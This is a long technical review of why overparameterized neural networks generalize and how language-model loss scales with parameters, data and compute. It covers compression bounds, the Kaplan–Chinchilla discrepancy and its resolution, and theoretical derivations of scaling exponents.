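A larger model can have a smaller-norm solution because more solutions fit the data. Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten points using random features. With 40 features the norm was about 695, and with 4,000 it was about 159 and the curve was visibly smoother. They suggest that this is why test error falls again after its peak as models grow.

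But a small norm does not reliably indicate a good model. Zhang and colleagues found that the smallest-norm fit to MNIST had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error halved.

It is also unclear how much of the bias in real networks comes from gradient descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found some with low training loss. These networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. His explanation is that, in a large network, the vast majority of parameter settings that fit the training data also generalize.

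### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a reason why large networks might be necessary. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in input that caused it. If L is small, a slight alteration to an image cannot change the answer much. Their theorem concerns functions with p parameters and n noisy examples, each described by d numbers. Any such function that fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow must have, apart from constants and logarithms,

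L ≥ √(nd/p).

MNIST images have 784 pixels. With one parameter per example, L would have to be at least about √784, or 28. Keeping L near 1 takes about 784 parameters per example.

The proof adds up probabilities as the classical bound does. It starts with a single function, chosen before the examples are given random labels of +1 and −1. For the kinds of data the theorem covers, a smooth function of many variables has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match both labels. The probability that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). With N functions available, the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most N times as large, which stays tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L². Since ln N is roughly p, a smooth fit needs p to be at least about nd/L².

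The result depends on its assumptions about the data. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allowed any data within a bounded region and could prove only that L is at least about √(n/p). This bound lacks the factor d, so it does not imply that a smooth fit needs many more parameters than examples. The result also assumes that the weights stay within reasonable limits. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes that condition for networks with two layers, but some three-layer networks with enormous weights violate the law.

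A smooth fit is possible with enough parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke construct one with n(d + 1) parameters. They do not show that training will find it or that it will predict new examples correctly, and they call the connection with generalization an open problem. A developer can avoid the parameter requirement by stopping training before the network fits the noise.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" uses its theorem to estimate how large networks need to be, in a discussion it describes as highly speculative. After allowing for the fact that real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, it estimates that a robust MNIST classifier needs at least 1 to 10 million parameters. In an earlier experiment, accuracy on deliberately altered digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, at most a fifth of the estimated minimum, and reached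 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, the paper suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. This forecast can be tested, but the MNIST comparison suggests that it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Wilson's dissent

Wilson thinks much of the mystery comes from using the wrong bounds. He reproduces the main phenomena with simple models, including a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty on each term that grows with its degree. This polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise perfectly. He traces double descent back to at least 1989.

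The alternative he recommends is also decades old. Before seeing the data, assign every possible function h a share P(h) of a total of 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that this bound is essentially the classical one if N functions get equal shares. With unequal shares, a function with a large share gets a strong guarantee even if the class is huge. One way to assign shares is by compressed size, so that a function described in C bits gets a share of about 2^(−C).

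With 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has an added term of about 0.24 at 95% confidence. Fifty thousand random labels in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all cannot be compressed much below that. Its term is at least 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. Wilson's approach therefore distinguishes two cases that the classical bound could not. He cites a calculation that bounds the test error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

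Sterkenburg and colleagues are more skeptical of explanations that appeal to simplicity. How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that connects such simplicity with generalization. Wilson's bound does not supply one, because it holds for any shares fixed in advance, including shares that favour long descriptions. The bound is useful because training on real data tends to produce networks with short descriptions in the codes people have tried. Larger networks often compress better than smaller ones, and Wilson himself calls the reason an open question. He is right that theory can certify that a large network generalizes, but it does not yet explain why training produces a compressible network.

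### Bounds for language models

Compression also produced the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) bounded the average loss on new text from the same source as the training data. A bound of Wilson's type needs a loss with an upper limit, but this loss has none, since a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. They therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. If the guessing has weight α and there are V possible tokens, every token has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed ln(V/α).

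Their method worked for models with nearly a billion parameters, and larger models had better bounds. However, the guarantees applied to heavily compressed models that wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points. Because neighbouring tokens are not independent, they used mathematics for sequences in which each item depends on the ones before it. With so many more data points, they could compress the models less and still get a non-vacuous bound. They obtained bounds for models good enough that people use them, and for models as large as Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2-70B.

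These bounds limit how badly a model predicts text on average, but not its error rate on any downstream task, such as addition or translation. Nobody can calculate them before training, because they depend on the finished model's training loss and compressed size.

### Explaining generalization and predicting ability

A developer whose network has failed a task needs to know how large a network must be to get the answers right. Most of the theory described so far instead concerns the gap between performance on training data and on new data. A language model with the same loss on both generalizes perfectly in this sense, but may still be unable to add. Learning theorists call the error of the best function in a class the approximation error of that class. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that they can analyze this error only informally, because it depends on what people know about the task.

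The classical calculation helps little with the addition networks of Lee and colleagues. If capacity is roughly the number of parameters, 10.6 million parameters and 10,000 training sums give an added term of about 33, whether the network writes the digits of its answers in the usual order or in reverse. Yet reversing the digits raised accuracy from 87% to almost 100%. Simon and colleagues want theorists to aim for accurate predictions of typical behaviour, even if that means giving up rigorous worst-case guarantees. A theory of that kind might have predicted the difference.

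A compression bound might also have distinguished the two networks, but only after they were trained, and by then it is easier to test them. A trained network is a single classifier chosen before the test, so the simple inequality for one classifier applies, whatever the network's size. With a test of 10,000 new sums, the true error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the measured one at 95% confidence, provided that future sums come from the same source as the test.

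## Scaling experiments: how predictably training loss falls

Training a large network can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers want a forecast before they start. Scaling experiments let them forecast the loss. Researchers train small networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to a size they have not tried. They can then check the forecast by training a network of that size, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

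Forecasts of training loss have been accurate when they extend moderately beyond the measured range. But a flawed experiment can also produce an almost perfectly smooth curve, and such flaws encouraged developers to build language models several times too large for their compute budgets.

### From more data to larger models

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) began by varying the amount of data, training networks on subsets of large training sets, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset, they searched for the network size and settings that gave the lowest error on examples not used for training. The experiments covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and used about 50 years of processor time.

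In all four fields the error followed a power law,

error = k / m^s,

where m is the number of training examples, k is a constant and the scaling exponent s sets how fast the error falls. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. Most earlier theory predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues measured values between 0.07 and 0.35. The difference is large in practice. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data. With the 0.128 they found for translation, it takes about 225 times as much.

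Better network designs lowered the whole line but did not make it steeper. The line also flattens at both ends, because a network with very little data can do no better than guess, and with enough data the error levels off at a floor that no network can get below.

Network size was harder to account for. Researchers knew that deeper and wider image networks did better, but they had no formula for how much the error would fall (*Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, 2021). According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a formula in 2020 that covers size and data together.

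Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made scaling laws famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as the other factors did not limit performance. The exponent for parameters was 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network mattered much less. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network of similar size.

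### Dividing a compute budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger network and more training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied this choice at DeepMind with more than 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They described the final loss of a network with N parameters, trained on D tokens, by the formula

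L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no predictor could know the first word of a document. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the network is trained. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. Theorists have suggested reasons for the power laws, but the five constants come from fitting the formula to finished training runs.

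The cost of training is easier to work out. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the gradient takes about four more. The total compute is therefore

C ≈ 6ND.

If C is fixed, choosing N also fixes D at C/6N, and the loss becomes

L = E + A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b.

Adding parameters lowers the second term and raises the third. At the lowest point the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

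a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b.

At that point, a 1% increase in parameters saves as much loss as the matching 1% cut in tokens costs. Solving for N and D gives the best split:

N_best = G(C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D_best = (1/G)(C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)).

If a and b are equal, the number of parameters and the number of tokens both grow with the square root of compute. A developer with 100 times the compute should then use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

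For example, Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and used about 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, so C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which give a G of about 1.345 and an exponent b/(a+b) of about 0.4516. The best network for Gopher's budget therefore has about 32 billion parameters. The table compares this split with Gopher and with Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on roughly the same budget to test their conclusions. The losses are calculated from the formula, not measured.

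| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Best split | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.109 | 0.132 | 1.931 |

Gopher's shortage of data adds almost five times as much to its calculated loss as its limited size does. Without more data, even unlimited parameters would lower that loss by no more than 0.052. If Gopher had failed some test because its loss was too high, enlarging the network would have been a poor way to fix it.

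Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Gopher scored 60.0%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and stored its weights more precisely. In a trial with a smaller model, these two changes helped on their own. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison between two networks of similar proportions, each trained with 10^21 FLOP. The one with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, beat the one with 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended.

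### Why the formula gave 32 billion

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a network with 70 billion parameters even though their own formula gives 32 billion. They also had two other methods, which located the best size more directly. In one, they trained networks of many sizes on each of nine budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Together, the three methods suggested between 40 and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, with the lowest figure coming from the formula.

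In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the results, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. They found that part of the error arose because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28. With the unrounded constants, the best size is 40 billion parameters. The original fitting software had also stopped too early. The refitted constants give about 72 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, which agrees well with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself.

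The early stop also made the original results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that confidence intervals this narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500.

Small errors in a loss formula can greatly change its estimate of the best network size, because the loss barely changes near that size. In the table, going from 32 to 70 billion parameters raises the calculated loss by only 0.006. A formula can therefore predict the loss accurately and still be off by a factor of two about how large a network to build, though a mistake of that size would raise the loss only slightly.

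Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also pay to run the model afterward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they now often train small models on far more data than this ratio would give, because small models are cheaper to run.

### Two scaling laws that disagreed

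Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute to increase model size. For a tenfold increase in compute, they suggested 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both by a factor of about 3.2. The difference grows with the budget. At Gopher's compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a model with about 800 billion parameters, more than eleven times the size of Chinchilla.

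Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the earlier rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. So it matters why two careful studies of similar networks reached such different conclusions.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had set the rate to decline over about 130 billion tokens, so a network they measured much earlier was still training at a high rate and had a higher loss than it would have had under a shorter schedule. That could make training on small amounts of data look less useful than it was.

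Porian and colleagues tested this explanation in more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first copied Kaplan and colleagues' method, then corrected it in steps. The table shows the exponent relating compute to the best number of parameters. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and training data should grow equally fast. R² measures how closely the results follow a power law, and 1 is a perfect fit.

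| Method | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original method | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also count the final layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune the settings for each size, with no decline | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The replication's exponent starts well above the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, because they had adjusted theirs for batch size, the number of tokens per training step. Without that adjustment, their exponent was 0.88.

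The final layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted parameters and compute. Omitting it misses about 10% of the total in Porian and colleagues' large models, but about 90% in their smallest. The small networks therefore looked much smaller than they were, and the best network size seemed to grow faster with the compute budget than it actually did.

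The warmup caused a similar distortion. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every network size, and the smallest networks should have finished training before then. The extra tokens they needed to get through it inflated the best amount of data at small budgets, which made that amount appear to grow slowly as budgets increased.

Adjusting the learning-rate decline, the cause Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, barely changed the exponent. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, the best small networks trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one optimizer setting separately for each network size, which brought the exponent to almost exactly 0.5 without any decline in the learning rate. The decline still lowers the loss, but it has little effect on the best split between size and data.

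Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had also excluded embeddings, the parameters that convert each token into a list of numbers, from their parameter counts. Pearce and Song assumed that Hoffmann's formula was correct and calculated the exponent it would produce over the range of model sizes Kaplan and colleagues used, without counting embeddings. They got a value between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five networks with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same training runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

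One study regards the parameter count as the main cause of the disagreement. Porian and colleagues give more weight to warmup and tuning, partly because they set out to explain the unadjusted 0.88. Neither study supports the learning-rate explanation.

Kaplan and colleagues sensibly excluded embeddings because networks of different depths then fell on a single curve, but this cleaner curve predicted large networks less well. In the R² column, the copy of the flawed method even fits a power law slightly better than the corrected method does. A close fit to small networks is therefore weak evidence that the same line continues to large ones.

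Extending the curve to larger training runs is a better check. After tuning, Porian and colleagues trained a network of 901 million parameters with about three times the compute of their largest earlier run, and its loss was close to the forecast. Curves from their less carefully tuned experiments extrapolated poorly.

### When a badly tuned network looks too small

Lourie and colleagues focused on hyperparameter tuning. They fitted scaling laws to networks of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked their methods on networks of 67 to 134 million, and reserved networks of 268 million for the final test. At each size, they tried many random combinations of hyperparameters and took the best results.

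With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. All four fits were judged against the same well-tuned larger networks, so the differences came from the search at small sizes.

Other choices mattered less to whether a law appeared. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, because Lourie and colleagues judged how well each law predicts the loss, while Pearce and Song measured the best split of a budget, which is much more sensitive to the counting method. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error on the test by 98%, but the law was recognizable without it.

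Small networks need such a long search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The larger networks also trained on more data, and Lourie and colleagues find that more parameters and more data both make tuning easier.

This can mislead a developer who tries only a few settings. Suppose she tests four random combinations at each of these two sizes. The chance that all four miss the good region is 0.921^4, or about 72%, for the small network, and 0.719^4, or about 27%, for the large one. The large network will tend to look better even if both could reach the same best loss. If she saw the small network fail and the large one succeed, she would naturally conclude that the first was too small.

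Porian and colleagues found that correcting the warmup and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets, but by very little at large ones. By Hoffmann's published formula, a network with 10 million parameters would need nearly three times as many to lower its loss by 0.5 through size alone. This comparison is rough, because the formula is based on networks with at least 70 million parameters.

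Poor tuning can also understate the benefit of size, as when a wide network keeps a learning rate chosen for a narrow one. A fair comparison requires a proper search for good settings at both sizes, and the search takes far less compute for the small network. If data grows in proportion to parameters, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a single run with a billion parameters uses more compute than 60,000 runs with 4 million. A developer who has tried only a handful of settings on a small network has little reason to train a large one yet.

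### How far the curves can be trusted

Lourie and colleagues' final test used a network about eight times as large as any in the fit. They are much less confident about longer extrapolations. When they repeated the fit with independent sets of 128 runs at each of four small sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. This is mainly because E, the loss that remains when size and data are unlimited, is hard to estimate from small networks, whose losses are far above it. At large sizes, E makes up most of the loss.

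Even much larger experiments leave E uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69, while Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82 from a subset of the same results. The difference of 0.13 is more than twice the calculated gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The other constants partly offset this difference within the range of the data, but they may not do so far outside that range.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best loss does not follow a perfectly straight line as compute grows, so separate fits to their smaller and larger models lead to different projections. They ignored the bend in their main analysis and warned that they might be overestimating the best model size for large budgets. They had only two comparable large models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with nothing in between to check the fit.

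Lourie and colleagues show how this uncertainty affects the choice of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The original design put them after each main step, and most current designs put them before it. Lourie and colleagues trained both versions with 4 million and 34 million parameters, fitted a scaling law to each version, and checked the laws at 134 million. The newer design did better over this range and was easier to tune.

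Beyond it, the forecast depended on an assumption about E. If the two designs share the same floor, the newer one stays ahead, but if each has its own, the older one eventually overtakes it at some size larger than any tested. Both assumptions predicted the 134-million-parameter networks about equally well. Lourie and colleagues chose the newer design because of its results near the data and because it was easier to tune. They advise against picking a model only because it has the lowest extrapolated loss.

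## Mathematical derivations of scaling laws

Lourie and colleagues' forecasts diverged for large networks because runs with small networks did not determine the shape of the curve. A mathematical derivation might predict that shape from properties of the data and the network. It would have to explain why the loss follows a power law. It would also have to give the exponent before anyone fits a learning curve, because a theory with an adjustable constant can match almost any exponent afterwards. Simon and colleagues call a quantitative prediction of this kind a decisive test.

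The simplest derivation gives an exponent much larger than the one measured in language models, so theorists have to explain why these models learn so slowly. Suppose a program predicts each token from the one before it by counting how often each token followed each other token in D training tokens. The error in these frequencies shrinks as 1/√D. The loss depends on the square of that error, so it approaches its floor as 1/D, as Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov show in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). This is an exponent of 1, which *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls "trivial", and it means that doubling the data halves the loss above the floor. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the exponent for data is 0.28, so doubling the data lowers the data-dependent part of the loss by only 18%.

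### Predicting an exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that more training data lets a model use words further back in the text. It derives the scaling exponent for data from two measurements of text.

The first measurement is how strongly tokens n positions apart are related. For each pair of tokens u and v, they calculate

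C(n) = P(u, then v n positions later) − P(u)P(v),

which is zero if tokens at that distance have nothing to do with each other. The values form a large table, and the strength of its strongest pattern falls roughly as n^(−β). A table estimated from D tokens also contains sampling noise of about D^(−1/2). A pattern stands out only if it is stronger than the noise, so the greatest distance at which a model can learn anything useful is about

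n* ≈ D^(1/(2β)).

The second measurement is how much a longer context helps. Even a perfect predictor that sees only the previous n tokens has some uncertainty about the next one. This uncertainty falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks as n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives

loss − floor ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data makes the usable context 3.7 times as long, which lowers the avoidable loss by about 35%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, β is 0.94 and γ is 0.265, which gives an exponent of 0.141.

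Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. They tuned the hyperparameters for every amount and checked that larger models did no better, so that only the data limited the loss. The table shows the exponents they predicted, plus or minus one standard error, and 95% confidence intervals for the exponents of the measured curves.

| Text | Predicted exponent | Fitted to the five smallest datasets | Fitted to more datasets |
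|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.172–0.198 | 0.177–0.195 | 0.149–0.175 (twelve) |
| WikiText | 0.116–0.166 | 0.132–0.155 | 0.147–0.161 (eight) |

The agreement is impressive because nobody adjusted the formula to fit these curves. On TinyStories, however, the fitted exponent falls steadily as larger datasets are included. This may be because the usable context is approaching the longest context the model accepts, where Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail, but a curve that was never quite a power law would show a similar decline.

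A second test plotted the loss against the amount of data separately for each context length n. According to the theory, these curves should all coincide when the loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β). They coincided closely for models built like GPT-2. For a model built like Meta's LLaMA, the TinyStories curves coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25 for the overall loss, yet that loss still fell at about the rate predicted from the measured β. Cagnetta and colleagues leave this discrepancy for future work.

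### What the derivation takes for granted

A model can have a high loss because it ignores distant tokens or because it makes poor use of nearby ones. The derivation assumes that the loss from poor use of nearby tokens disappears quickly. If that loss shrinks as D^(−δ), the exponent for the whole loss is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues checked contexts of up to 12 tokens in a GPT-2-style model and found that δ was always larger.

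Whether the assumption holds depends on the network, so no measurement of the text can show it in advance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and for programs that count word sequences. Convolutional networks can also beat the predicted rate on some artificial data with a hierarchical structure, because they recognize a pattern wherever it occurs. The formula therefore applies to a class of networks, and so far the only way to find out whether a network belongs to that class is to train it.

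Estimating γ also requires trained models. Researchers can estimate β by counting pairs of tokens, but counting doesn't work for γ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so most long contexts never occur twice. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of models trained on their largest datasets. For WikiText, only the first three points on the relevant curve had settled enough to use. Several architectures gave consistent values, which supports their view that γ is a property of the text, but a developer who wanted to use the formula would still have to train at least one good model first.

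Barkeshli and colleagues warn that fitting a power law without a floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Cagnetta and colleagues appear to fit the loss without subtracting a floor, both when they estimate γ and when they measure the final exponent. The comparison may still be fair because they treat the floor the same way in both fits. But their 0.185 is not comparable with Hoffmann's 0.28, which comes from a formula that includes a floor.

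The theory applies only when training is limited by data. It gives no exponent for parameters, so developers can't use it to decide how to divide a compute budget. It predicts how steeply the loss falls but not its value, and two architectures with the same exponent could differ greatly in loss. The usable context in these experiments reached a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while companies train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. In WikiText the correlations start to fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so there is little reason to assume that one value of β holds over contexts that long.

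### Rival explanations

An older explanation derives the exponent from the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so mathematicians describe them as lying on a surface, or manifold, whose dimension d is the number of ways they vary. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, predict that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, N, with an exponent of about 4/d. Roughly, N parameters can divide the surface into N cells, each with a side of about N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function in each cell, its error there scales as the square of the side, or N^(−2/d). The loss scales as the square of the error, or N^(−4/d).

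With two dimensions, doubling the parameters would cut the avoidable loss to a quarter. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 would correspond to about 53 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relationship by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks, which let them vary the number of dimensions. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type models.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) develops the same idea and reports experiments on images. Merging categories into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, while changing the images or adding noise to them had a strong effect. In these experiments, the exponents therefore depended much more on the images than on the number of categories.

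Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the ones it needs most often. They assume that the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−α), where α is greater than 1. If each skill takes about the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters can learn a number of skills proportional to N. The remaining loss is the total frequency of the skills it has not learned, which is proportional to N^(−(α−1)). For data, skill k appears about D·k^(−α) times in the training set, so a network that needs a fixed number of examples per skill learns skills up to about k = D^(1/α), and the loss falls as D^(−(α−1)/α).

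This account is attractive because it explains how many sudden gains, each too small to see, can add up to a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues tested it on artificial tasks, then used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills followed a power law with roughly the right exponent. But the sorting requires a trained model, so researchers can't use it to predict the exponent before training.

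Other comparisons are less favourable. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, puts a published estimate for natural text into the same formulas and gets exponents of 0.25 for parameters and 0.2 for data, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 and 0.095. Part of the gap may come from Kaplan's formula, which has no floor on the loss. The skills model also always gives parameters the larger exponent, while Kaplan's larger exponent is for data. Hoffmann's published values, 0.34 and 0.28, match the predicted order, though Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in that fit. Measured exponents vary so much between studies that Dębowski doubts whether any such derivation can account for all of them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one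 for training steps.

Dębowski's own derivation begins with Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. His proof needs that power to be greater than 1. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) reports powers of 0.935 and 0.944 in two collections of English text. When the power is below 1 and the vocabulary is large, rare words together account for most of the words used. Enoch and Dohmatob's simplified model, which predicts each word from the previous one, then removes almost none of the avoidable error if its width is tiny compared with the vocabulary. Their formulas closely matched experiments on both collections, but they say that explanations from first principles remain limited even in settings this simple.

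The dimension and skills accounts may each be right in different circumstances. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a mathematical model in which related data points join into clusters. Depending on how readily they join, the model produces either separate skills of unequal size or something like a continuous surface.

### Superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines how language models represent features internally. A model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, as lists of at most a few thousand numbers. It can do this through superposition, in which the lists for different features overlap and interfere with one another.

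They studied a small network that compresses 10,240 features into m numbers and tries to recover them. They controlled how many features the network represented by changing a setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights. With little superposition, the network stored the most common features cleanly and ignored the rest. Its loss was the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the skills model, so it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

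With strong superposition, the model represented every feature, but all of them with some interference. When many directions share m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. The loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. Only very steep frequency distributions gave a different exponent. Liu and colleagues also examined four families of published language models and found strong superposition and losses that matched the prediction.

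If developers increase a transformer's layers and width in proportion, its parameter count N grows roughly as the cube of the width m. A loss proportional to 1/m therefore falls as N^(−1/3), which is close to the exponent of 0.34 in Hoffmann's formula. But Kaplan and colleagues compared networks with 6 and 48 layers and found similar losses at similar sizes, although the shallower network must have been almost three times as wide. If interference explains most of the avoidable loss, the wider network should have had a much lower loss, unless having fewer layers raised its loss by about as much as the extra width lowered it. The small network of Liu and colleagues has no transformer layers, so it can't be used to test whether this happened.

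The four explanations require different measurements before they yield a number.

| Explanation | Predicted exponent | What a researcher must measure first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer usable context | γ/(2β) for data | How correlations and uncertainty fall with distance |
| Dimension of the data | 4/d for parameters | The dimension d |
| Separate skills | α − 1 for parameters, (α − 1)/α for data | How often the model needs each skill |
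| Strong superposition | 1 for width | Whether superposition is strong |

### Power laws without power laws in the data

The context and skills derivations both assume a power law in the text and derive one in the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the text needs a power law for the loss to follow one. They built a network of 8,192 points, linking each pair with the same probability, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to one of its neighbours. Neither the links nor the sequences contain a power law, and the influence of earlier points decays exponentially.

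The losses of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential fits had about 7 times the squared error of power-law fits for parameters and 24 times for data. Simple counting achieves an exponent of 1 for data on this task, so the transformers' slower improvement must be due at least partly to the network or its training. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence for any explanation that starts from a power law in the data.

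Barkeshli and colleagues also simplified real text in stages. They trained language models with four, two and one layers on web pages and generated text from each, then generated text in which each token depends only on the previous one. As the text became simpler, the parameter exponent changed steadily, but the data exponent stayed near 0.5.

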